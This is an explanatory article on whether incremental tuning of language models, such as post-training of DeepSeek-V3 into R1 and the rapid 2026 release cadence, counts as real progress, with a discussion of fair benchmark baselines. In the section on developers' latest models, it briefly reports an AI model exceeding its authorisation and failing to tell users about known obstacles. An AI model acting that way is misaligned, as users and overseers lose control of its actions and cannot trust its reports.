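# Does incremental tuning of existing AI models count as real progress?

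## What does it mean to call a new model a tuned version of an old one?

A large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. The companies that build LLMs sell them as numbered versions, such as GPT-4 and then GPT-5, and often release a new version within months of the last. Each release renews an argument between people who take it as evidence that the field is advancing and people who say the company has only tuned what it already had.

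The two sides often talk about different things, because "tuning" and "fundamental advance" can each refer to several quite different kinds of work. It helps to look at the work itself first.

### One small model, start to finish

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, published code that builds a small chatbot from scratch. Running it takes about four hours on eight rented processors and costs about $100. Karpathy (2025) says in *nanochat* that talking to the chatbot is like talking to a kindergartener. It is still a useful example because it is built in the same broad stages as a commercial model and the code is short enough to read.

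The *architecture* is the design of the network. nanochat is a transformer, the design that nearly all current LLMs share, and has 20 layers. The *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers inside that design, and this model has about 561 million of them. According to a nanochat model card on the hosting site Hugging Face, each layer has about 19.7 million parameters, and two other blocks have about 84 million each. The block at the entrance turns pieces of words into numbers, and the one at the exit does the reverse. The architecture determines how many parameters there are and how they connect, but not their values. Before training, those values are mostly random and the model's output is gibberish.

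*Pretraining* comes first and takes up most of the run. The network takes a stretch of web text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the true next token more probable, and repeats the process on another stretch. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who wrote about the release, puts the text at about 24 gigabytes. Karpathy's rule of thumb of twenty tokens per parameter gives about 11 billion tokens. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a document but has had little training in answering questions.

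All the training after that is *post-training*, and nanochat has three rounds of it. Willison counts 568,000 examples in the first round, mostly conversations, with some multiple-choice questions and school maths, and 21,400 in the second. In both rounds the network still learns to predict tokens, but from the kind of text a chatbot should write. The last round is reinforcement learning (RL). Karpathy explained the general procedure to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. The model makes many attempts at a maths problem, a checker compares the final answers with the right one, and training makes every step of the successful attempts more likely. He thinks this is crude, because an attempt can include several wrong approaches before it reaches the right answer, and the procedure rewards those too.

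Post-training had very uneven effects. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the model scored 2.5% after the first round, 4.6% after the second and 7.6% after RL. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gets 25%, the second round raised the score from 31.1% to 31.5%, and on the harder of two science tests the score fell from 28.8% to 28.1%. These results come from a single run of a tiny model, so the small differences may be noise. The tripling in maths is less likely to be noise, and it happened without any change to the architecture or the number of parameters.

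The developer also has to choose the *hyperparameters*, the settings that training doesn't alter, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how many examples go into each update). In a later version of *nanochat*, the user sets only the number of layers, and the code works out the width of the network, the learning rate and the rest. Layers and width are also part of the architecture, so the terms "hyperparameters" and "architecture" overlap a little. The *training recipe* is the whole set of such choices, including the data and the schedule.

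The last term, *harness*, means the software around a finished model. Nekochu's *nanochat d24* gives an example in which a slightly larger version of the model works out a shopping bill. The model writes the multiplication between two special markers, ordinary software runs it as Python code and inserts the result, and the model continues writing from there. A better harness can therefore raise a model's score without changing its parameters.

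### What "adjusting parameters" can mean

All neural network training adjusts parameters. Critics sometimes say that a new release merely does this, but that description doesn't distinguish a large advance from a small one. Pretraining adjusts 561 million random numbers until the model produces English. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, uses the same verb for post-training, in which people rate a model's outputs and the system "adjusts parameters" so that good outputs score higher.

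People usually mean that the new model came from a change of hyperparameters, a change of recipe, or more post-training on an existing base. These changes have very different effects in nanochat. A user who runs short of memory can halve the number of examples each processor handles at once, from 32 to 16. The code compensates by doing more passes, and the result should be practically the same model. The same user can raise the number of layers from 20 to 26 and download more text. This also takes only a few edited lines, but training starts again from random parameter values, and the new model slightly outperforms GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, on a combined benchmark. Of these changes, only the RL round starts from the existing parameters and shifts them, so "a tuned version of the old model" is an exact description only of its result.

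A more charitable reading of "merely" is that the second stage of training is small next to the first. This was once fair. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, CEO of Claude's developer Anthropic, described the models of 2020 to 2023 as pretrained on ever more text "with a tiny bit of other training on top". He added that RL had become a new focus of spending in 2024. The sums were still small when he wrote, but companies were working to raise them to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. The share of training that comes after pretraining varies by model and date, so one can't infer it from the word "tuning".

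### New method, new ability, new pace

The word "fundamental" has the same problem. An advance may be fundamental because the method is new, because the model can do something its predecessors couldn't, or because progress has sped up. Two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released around the start of 2025 show that these don't always occur together, though people tend to assume they do.

Amodei credited DeepSeek-V3's engineers with real innovations in how the model stores its intermediate results and in "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Yet he put its performance close to that of US models seven to ten months older, so the ability wasn't new. He argued that the pace of progress wasn't new either. He took the cost of reaching a given level of performance to be falling about fourfold a year, and he placed V3 about a factor of two behind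 the leading US models. A model that much weaker, a year later, should cost about eight times less to train, and V3's cost was at best that low. The argument depends on Amodei's own guess at the trend and on internal figures from his company, which competes with DeepSeek. He gave those figures only as "a few $10M's". But the form of the argument is sound, because a new technique can yield just the improvement that the existing trend predicts.

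R1, the model that followed weeks later, was the reverse case. DeepSeek took V3 and added an RL stage that, in Amodei's judgement, essentially replicated what OpenAI had already done with its model o1. He found R1 much less interesting as engineering. It was also the one that set off the public excitement and a fall of about 17% in Nvidia's share price. Training of this kind greatly improves performance in mathematics and competitive programming, so DeepSeek's line of models gained an ability through a method that was no longer new. (Whether V3 already had that ability in some unreliable form is a separate dispute.)

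The pace of progress can also change without a breakthrough. Amodei wrote that AI companies regularly find small efficiency gains, often of about 1.2 times, and only rarely very large ones. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms increased efficiency by about 1.68 times a year; in 2025 he guessed that the yearly gain was about four times. If the gains simply multiply, about three improvements of 1.2 times a year would produce the first rate, and seven or eight would produce the second. A field could therefore move from one rate to the other through small improvements alone. The older estimate leaves out hardware and some kinds of efficiency, so the two aren't quite comparable, and the calculation illustrates the possibility without proving that it happened.

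A large improvement may also reflect an ordinary yearly pace. According to the later *nanochat* documentation, a model of GPT-2's ability cost $43,000 to train in 2019 and now costs $48. The cost fell about 900-fold over six or seven years, or roughly threefold a year.

### How big is a paradigm?

People who want a stronger word than "advance" usually use "paradigm shift", which comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn divided the history of a science into long normal periods and occasional revolutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that in normal science, researchers share theories, instruments and standards, and solve puzzles they have good reason to think they can solve. Normal science makes progress by accumulating these solutions. A revolution revises the shared commitments,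 usually after persistent failures have undermined confidence in them, and the new science may be unable for a while to explain some things the old science could. Kuhn held that revolutions are qualitatively different from normal science, not just faster periods of it.

By Kuhn's standard, adding a reinforcement learning stage to a transformer looks like normal science, however much it improves the results. A revolution would require researchers to give up commitments they now share, perhaps including next-token prediction as the foundation, and they might well accept worse scores on some familiar tests in the process.

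The economist Giovanni Dosi applied the idea to technology. In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, Dosi (1982) sought an explanation of technical change that didn't rely on market demand or scientific discovery alone. He defined a technological paradigm as engineers' shared view of which problems matter, which procedures to use on them and what knowledge is relevant. A trajectory is the path of improvement within a paradigm. A standard example is the microprocessor, whose basic design comes with a set of problems, such as how to make the chip smaller and more powerful. In these terms, successive versions of an LLM mostly follow a trajectory, while a new paradigm would mean engineers working on different problems with different knowledge. Careful readers of Dosi could disagree about how to classify RL, because it keeps the same network but changes the problem from predicting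 text to getting checkable answers right.

Neither scheme gives a measurable threshold, for much the same reason. For Kuhn, a paradigm's exemplary achievements supply the standard for judging new work, and there are no rules for weighing one puzzle against another. For Dosi, each paradigm has its own idea of what counts as progress. A benchmark score is also a standard internal to a paradigm, so even a steep rise doesn't by itself show that the paradigm has changed. *Technological Paradigms and the Measurement of Innovation* offers a formal definition meant to clarify the line between incremental and radical innovation. But the definition is designed to fit the premise that progress happens only through abrupt shifts, which is much of what the two sides here disagree about.

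In AI, the word "paradigm" has no fixed scope. Amodei called the 2024 turn to reinforcement learning a paradigm shift. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists landmarks from the neural networks of the 1950s through deep learning (2010) and the transformer (2017) to chain-of-thought reasoning (2024), and asks how far back in that list a "new paradigm" would have to branch off. Saying that AI needs a new paradigm means little without specifying that point.

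### The case for small steps and the case against

One camp holds that technology advances through repeated small gains. Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes this kind of work in his letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. Researchers have used up nearly all the open web, he writes, and now gather and clean data one specialism at a time, or build simulated environments in which a model can practise a narrow task such as using a web browser. He calls this piecemeal and laborious but still expects it to drive rapid progress, partly because the models generalise to a limited degree beyond what they have practised.

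An experiment by Karpathy points the same way. He rebuilt Yann LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and halved its error rate by applying algorithms from the next 33 years. To go further, he needed ten times the training data and much longer training. He told Patel he had concluded that everything has to improve at once and that no single factor matters much more than the others. This was one engineer's experiment on one very small network, and it can't show that the approach has no limit. Karpathy also counts two or three "seismic shifts" in his fifteen years or so in the field and expects more.

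The other camp says that small steps refine an approach but can't remove its limits. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is its best-known member. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said in April that current systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He chairs a company that has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative, so he has a stake in this view, as Amodei has in the opposite one.

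In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun described three limits. First, a model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the list of words is finite, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun thinks a system must instead learn an abstract description that leaves out the unpredictable detail, much as the gas laws ignore individual molecules. Second, systems lack a "world model", which would predict how an imagined action changes the present state of the world. A system with one could plan by searching for actions that lead to a goal. Third, experts can write example answers to common questions for post-training, but the number of possible questions is infinite, and a system that seemed brilliant will fail on some basic point because nobody trained it on that version of the question.

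These limits don't all apply equally to the models now on sale. LeCun applies the second to a "pure" LLM, and grants that systems that generate many candidate answers and select the best already do a form of search. The third is most serious where a human expert has to judge the answer. Software can check programs and mathematical proofs, as he also says, and extra training is then much cheaper.

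On the third limit, LeCun and Ng both see developers patching models one domain at a time, and both think people generalise much better from much less data. They disagree about how much each patch helps a model answer questions it wasn't trained on. Ng thinks it helps somewhat, which would be enough for steady tuning to keep improving models. LeCun thinks there will always be a long tail of questions that tuning doesn't reach.

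## What changes between one version of a model family and the next?

Whether a new version is just another patch depends on which stage of the work its developer redid. A buyer can't tell that from the version number, because developers give new numbers to several quite different kinds of change.

### What a new number can cover

The most expensive change is a new pretraining run, usually with more text or a revised architecture, after which the developer has to redo all the post-training. Continued pretraining is cheaper. The developer resumes next-token prediction on an existing base model, using additional text that might cover recent events or a neglected language, and the new version keeps most of what the old one learned.

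A developer can also keep the base model and change only the post-training. Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher quoted in Fast Company Middle East, describes companies applying different reinforcement learning or fine-tuning to a system they already have. They may also let it reason for longer before it answers, or enlarge its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. These changes are much quicker than pretraining from scratch. Longpre says such variants come out every week or two and compares them to software patches.

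Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model gets new parameters, but the aim is to copy existing abilities into a model that is cheaper to run. Rivals can also distill a model they don't own if they collect enough of its outputs. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against this in a November 2026 release, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

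Some changes need no training. A company could, for example, release a better harness, the software around the model, under a new version number. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. According to results in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 70.3% on it with the organisers' standard harness and 100% with a harness adapted to the model's provider. The first run cost about $24,200 and the second about $4,100.

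Safeguards can also separate one product from another. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 run on the same underlying model, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Fable blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has no such restrictions, but only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it. When Fable blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı*, a Turkish report, lists Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

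How much of this outsiders can detect depends mostly on whether the developer publishes the parameters, which lets anyone compare two versions directly. Otherwise, outsiders can measure scores, speed and price, and test how recent the model's knowledge is, but these clues are ambiguous. More recent knowledge suggests additional pretraining, but the developer could have started afresh or continued from an old base. A cheaper, faster version might be a smaller network or the same network on better hardware, and a price cut alone might only mean a lower profit margin. For closed models, most of what the public knows about training comes from the company or from people who have spoken to it.

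### From GPT-4o to o1 and o3

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, in May 2024. That September it introduced o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers and did far better at competition mathematics. GPT-4o "underpinned" o1, the later o3 and the smaller o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. If that is right, then although the new name suggested a new kind of model, OpenAI made the o-series by further training a base it already had.

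The Decoder makes this claim in passing and cites no source for it. In its announcement of o1, OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning, which trained the model to make good use of its chain of thought, and didn't name a base model. The shared base is therefore plausible but not established. The Decoder's report also doesn't rule out that OpenAI did some continued pretraining between o1 and o3.

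The Decoder suggests that a later model, GPT-5.5, could be a new base model, as GPT-4o was. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said GPT-5.5 completed a two-year research effort and was in many ways a beginning. His description is consistent with a new base model but doesn't confirm that GPT-5.5 is one.

### From DeepSeek-V3 to R1

The best public evidence that a company can get from an ordinary chatbot to a reasoning model without new pretraining comes from DeepSeek, which published both the parameters and the method. It started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network of 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training that followed.

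They first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to the base, without the usual round of example conversations. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. Software rewarded an answer for a correct final result, and separately for setting out its reasoning in the required format. An algorithm called GRPO then compared each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

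Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, the rest earn 0, and the format reward is the same for all. These points have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

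GRPO limits how much one update can change the model's behaviour and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy. The total change could still be large, because the team replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps during a run of 10,400 steps. At 512 answers a step, the model learned from about 5.3 million of its own attempts.

The effect is clearest on AIME 2024, a contest with whole-number answers for strong American school mathematicians. The model's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the run. When it answered each question repeatedly and submitted the most common result, it reached 86.7%. Accuracy and answer length both jumped when the team doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200.

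R1-Zero's output was hard to read, though, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. To make R1, the released model, the team started again from V3-Base and alternated between fine-tuning on examples and RL. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated, gives the size of the second set of examples as about 800,000. The table shows the scores that Guo and colleagues report at different stages of this training. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and ArenaHard compares a chatbot's answers to users' requests with those of an older GPT-4 model.

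| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9% | 75.8% | 53.6 |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 77.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | Then RL on reasoning tasks | 74.0% | 70.7% | 73.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | Then fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 75.6 |
| R1 | Then RL on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8% | 71.5% | 92.3 |

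R1-Zero already scored nearly as high as R1 in mathematics. R1's longer training process mainly made it a better assistant, and it did slightly worse than R1-Zero on the science questions. The gains also depended on where the team applied RL. Software engineering tests take a long time to run, so the team did little RL on those tasks, and R1 wasn't much better at them than V3.

The 15.6% score is for the base model, before any post-training. The V3 chatbot that people could use had been through some post-training and scored 39.2% on AIME in DeepSeek's tests. R1 therefore scored five times as high as the base model, but only about twice as high as the chatbot users already had.

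DeepSeek's cost estimates assume that a processor rents for $2 an hour. On that basis, V3 cost about $5.6 million to train, nearly all of it for pretraining. The RL run for R1-Zero cost about $202,000, creating the fine-tuning data about $10,000, and training R1 itself about $82,000. These sums cover the final runs and leave out salaries and failed experiments. Still, the post-training that turned V3-Base into a leading reasoning model cost roughly a twentieth as much as training V3.

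### The release pace in 2026

If a company can make a much better model from an old base for a small fraction of the price, it can also release models more often. In a September 2026 article for Fast Company, which the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat published in Arabic, the journalist Mark Sullivan (2026) counted eight flagship releases from Anthropic by then that year and six from OpenAI. Anthropic's average interval between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 days in the second half so far, while OpenAI's rose from 46 days to 51. The Arabic text calls OpenAI's change an acceleration, but a longer interval is a slowdown, so either the figures or the wording must be wrong. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese report, has the same totals and Anthropic intervals, but no half-year figures for OpenAI.

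Sullivan separates wholly new flagship models from repackaged ones, and finds that the time between new flagships hardly changed during 2026 at either company. He counts three releases of 22 September as repackaging. Two were OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, faster and cheaper models that apply the advances of GPT-6 Astra to everyday use. The third was Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic said matched the more expensive Fable 5.1 on most tasks and cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. He counts Grok 4.7, which SpaceXAI had released the day before, as wholly new.

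His distinction is useful, but it is based on what the products can do and what they cost, not how the companies made them. Opus 5.5 might have needed a lot of new training to match a more expensive model, and Grok 4.7 might have kept an old base model.

According to the Chinese report, Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, at gaps of 57 and 60 days. The Opus line kept a steady pace while the company's total number of releases rose, so at least some of the increase must have come from selling more lines at once. 新智元 also counts at least 28 flagships from ten Chinese developers over the same months. Including those from the two American companies, that is about one every six days. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, predicted one a day by early 2027, but he was extrapolating how often companies launch products, not how fast models improve.

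Companies also release models for reasons that have little to do with research. In the first week of September, four large US developers released updates within three days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, said that everyone was speeding up, partly because people had come back from their summer holidays. (IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) relays the remark from CNBC.) Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Sullivan that AI companies time their releases to hold market share, secure business customers or shape investors' expectations.

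A company can speed up releases in one model line while another stalls. Google released four models in its small, cheap Flash line in 106 days (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). Its larger Gemini 3.5 Pro was due in June but did not appear in that period. Google discarded internal candidates for Pro because they weren't enough of an improvement on Flash, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Shao cites. Flash models take less computing capacity to modify, so several teams can try different approaches in parallel. Their small size therefore partly explains their rapid release.

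The latest of the four, Gemini 3.8 Flash, came out three weeks after 3.7 at the same price per token. But it used about 30% more output tokens per task and took more turns when working as an agent, so at a high reasoning setting each task cost about 40% more. At least some of its gain may have come from doing more work on each task.

### What the developers say about their latest models

OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra mainly by its results. It beat GPT-6 Astra by 6.2 percentage points on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal test of long professional projects, while using 22% fewer output tokens. Its token prices are also 20% lower. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* attributes the better slides, spreadsheets and documents to training for that purpose. This sounds like post-training, though OpenAI doesn't use the word there.

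The version in between, GPT-6.1 Astra, never reached the public. OpenAI held it back in September because it wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). An essay in the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体, *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”*, claims without naming a source that OpenAI reworked 6.1 for a month and renumbered it 6.2. If that's true, 6.1 and 6.2 are stages in the training of a single model.

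The new Astra didn't improve on its predecessor in every respect. In an OpenAI test of long tasks, it failed to tell the user about a known obstacle 22.28% of the time, up from 11.09%, according to 钛媒体. Most of the user feedback Mowshowitz collected was negative, although people with very hard mathematical and scientific problems were often impressed.

Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 had up to 30% faster output, a lower price and about 55% fewer blocked requests than Fable 5.1. According to company figures reported by Webtekno, the score on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering test, rose from 56.3% to 69.9%, and the score for interpreting charts rose from 44.8% to 73.4%. These are large gains for a 0.1 change in version number, especially the gain in interpreting charts.

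Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and said it had used feedback on the previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, to improve coding, scientific work and image handling, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Claims Strong Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. CEO Sundar Pichai said Argon was released two weeks earlier, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon*. 钛媒体 dates Argon to late September, perhaps because Google announced it before many customers could use it. Either gap looks short for a new pretraining run on a frontier model, but companies can work on several models at once, so the timing is weak evidence about whether Carbon had one.

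The press reports on these launches cover scores, speed, prices and safeguards. They don't identify the base models, so a reader can't tell from them whether any of the three involved new pretraining.

### How far version numbers track new methods

Model names are only a limited guide to what changed between versions. The clearest change of method in these model families was the move to large-scale RL for reasoning, which OpenAI and DeepSeek both marked with new letters in the names o1 and R1. But the new names also misleadingly suggested a new base model. DeepSeek certainly kept its existing one, and OpenAI reportedly did too.

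A small change in version number can also involve a new method. Google says that long-running loops of AI agents evaluated and refined the underlying models for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Shao notes that this claim is more direct than those Google made about earlier Flash models, when it described similar loops for building a game and training a robotics model. If Google's description is accurate, the step from 3.7 to 3.8 may have involved a more novel method than many whole-number upgrades did. GPT-5.5 would be a similar case if it did have a new base model.

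Within a single model line, a higher version number usually means a later model that its developer considers better overall. The number is much less informative across lines or companies, since a 0.1 increase at one company may involve more training than a whole-number increase at another. Of the lines covered here, DeepSeek's is the only one where an outsider can say with confidence what changed, because the company published the training steps and the parameters.

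## Does the measured gain survive a fair comparison?

Developers usually back a new version with higher scores. Depending on how they made the comparison, the change they advertise may explain only part of the difference. They may have prepared the old method less carefully than the new one. The test may also be too noisy to measure the difference, or its questions may have been in the model's training data.

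### Extra tuning for the new method

The result of a training run depends on its hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, and finding good values takes many trial runs. People who invent a method adjust these settings repeatedly as they develop it. For the baseline, the older method they compare it with, they often copy a score from an earlier paper or reuse someone else's settings. The new method then scores higher partly because it was tuned more.

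Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) measured this effect in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, using networks that came before the transformer. The standard design was the LSTM, from 1997, which reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Two newer designs, the Recurrent Highway Network (RHN) and one found by an automated search (NAS), had beaten it in published results. The team gave all three the same parameter budget and the same automatic tuning program, which could need more than a thousand trial runs for a single design.

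The table shows perplexity on Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

| Design | Best earlier published score | Score after equal tuning (24 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 62.4 (54 million) | 59.7 |

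The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. It improved by almost 11 points and the RHN by only about 3, probably because the RHN's inventors had already tuned it heavily, which Melis and colleagues call "nearly unavoidable during model development". They treat a gap of one point as meaningful, so the LSTM's lead over NAS is small but probably real. They didn't get the same reversal on a third dataset, where they trained for about a tenth as long as the RHN's inventors had. There the LSTM only matched the RHN they trained, and both did slightly worse than the best published RHN.

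A better training recipe can also make an old network competitive with larger ones. ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2015, originally classified 75.3% of ImageNet test images correctly. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) raised this to 80.4% without changing the architecture. Their recipe blends training images, measures errors differently and uses another optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters). ResNet-152, which has more than twice as many parameters, gets 78.3% with its original recipe.

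Part of that gain came from training for longer. The 80.4% recipe goes through the training images 600 times, compared with 90 in the original. A shorter version, with 100 passes on smaller images, reached 78.1%, so a little over half of the five-point gain needed hardly any extra training.

Training both models with the same recipe doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Wightman and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size. With the recipe they developed for ResNet-50, ResNet-50 had the higher accuracy, 79.9% to 79.6%. With their recipe for DeiT-S, DeiT-S led by 80.4% to 79.2%. They would ideally give each design its own best recipe, but nobody can search every recipe. Using the better of these two recipes for each model puts DeiT-S half a point ahead.

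### Do new architectures help when the recipe stays the same?

By 2021 researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the transformer, the default design for text models, but hardly anyone used them. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt many of these variants in one codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They pretrained each variant with almost the same settings and kept either its parameter count or its computation close to that of a 223-million-parameter baseline. They then fine-tuned the variants for language understanding, summarisation and question answering, and separately trained each one to translate English into German.

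Most of the variants didn't help. The ones that did were mainly small changes, changes that made the model larger or slower, or ideas whose inventors had worked in the same codebase. The success of that last group suggests that details of the code matter a good deal. One of the small changes, SwiGLU, uses a different formula for part of each layer. It raised the average score on a set of language-understanding tests from 71.7 to 76.0 without making the model larger or slower.

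One objection is that fixed settings handicap a new method that may need different ones. Narang and colleagues tested this by tuning the Universal Transformer, which applies one block of layers repeatedly. Only two of the 25 configurations they ran beat their first attempt. The best lowered the loss (the measure of prediction error) from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.18. They also argue that a useful change should work without delicate settings, and that if settings were the whole problem, a few more variants should have done well by chance. These arguments are reasonable, but they tuned only one variant this way, and the ResNet example shows how a shared recipe can favour one model over another.

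In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models, and with SwiGLU now part of the baseline. They tested 19 modifications (their count of 20 includes the baseline) on 1.2-billion-parameter models and averaged the accuracy over 12 tests. They also trained the baseline three times with different seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training. Its score varied by about 0.2 points around an average of 48.3%.

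Six modifications beat the baseline by more than twice that variation, six fell short by as much, and seven landed in between. But someone who tests 19 useless changes at the usual 5% threshold has about a 62% chance of seeing at least one false success. When Zhao and colleagues corrected for this, only two improvements survived. The better one, Softpick, gained 0.9 points. With the other, HybridNorm, training broke down in all three attempts when they moved to 3 billion parameters.

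The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its results at the larger size support. All seven promising modifications that finished training at that size beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The team trained the larger baseline only once, so one unlucky run could make all seven look better than they are. But that run would have to be very unlucky, because even the smallest gain is more than four times the variation the team saw at 1.2 billion parameters. More likely, several of these changes help a little and the smaller experiment was too noisy to confirm it.

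The failures don't necessarily show that the modifications are weak, since a replication can also fail because it is incomplete. The team's version of one modification, HyperConnections, left out part of the original design, whose inventors had reported gains in a far larger model.

### The optimizer that was twice as fast

Researchers have also claimed large gains from new optimizers. AdamW has been the standard choice for years, and many papers have proposed replacements with claimed training speedups of 1.4 to 2 times. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that several of these papers had compared their optimizers against AdamW with settings from GPT-3, which dates from 2020. On a model of about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW itself up to twice as fast, a gain comparable to those claimed for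 the replacements.

The team then compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They used between one and eight times the standard amount of text, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. In the smaller experiments they tuned each optimizer one setting at a time. They tried every value on a list, kept any that helped, and repeated this for all the settings until nothing improved. From these results they learned which settings have to change as models grow. For the largest models they predicted good values from the smaller runs, and a full search for AdamW confirmed that the predictions were close.

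To measure speed, they fitted a curve for AdamW at each model size:

loss = α × D^(−B) + β

Here D is the number of training tokens, and α, B and β are constants that they estimated from the runs. From the curve they could read off how many tokens AdamW would need to match a rival's loss:

speedup = tokens AdamW would need ÷ tokens the rival used

If a rival reaches some loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3. (This is close to the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise under an old method to match a new one, but it counts tokens.)

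No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best group, which includes Muon, treats each layer's parameters as a matrix rather than a list of separate numbers. It was about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models of up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size the gain no longer showed up in practical tests, where the AdamW model averaged 67.2% and the Muon model 67.0%. These optimizers also need more computation per step, which Wen and colleagues put at under 10% extra in a good implementation, but even that could offset most of a 1.1-fold saving in tokens.

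The effect in commercial models, which are much larger, is less clear. A curve fitted to 16 of the team's runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and the standard amount of text, but that is well beyond the sizes they trained. In the smaller models, the advantage of matrix methods grew with the amount of text per parameter, and developers often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. At least one developer has chosen a variant of Muon for a large model, China's Kimi K2.

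Careful benchmarks can also disagree. Another team, working concurrently, ranked Muon below Mars, a modified form of AdamW. Wen and colleagues think the other team's smaller batches and lighter tuning explain most of the difference. They also found that two optimizers can swap ranks during a run, so a comparison partway through training may give the wrong ranking. Researchers also can't use the same settings for every optimizer, because the optimizer Lion worked best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) of about 0.6, while AdamW worked best at about 0.1.

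The twofold gain from the learning rate gives some support to both sides of the dispute over tuning. The gain is real for anyone using the old setting, and it needed no new idea. But a developer can get it only once, and one that already tunes its runs well gains nothing.

### How much can a score move by chance?

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

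standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

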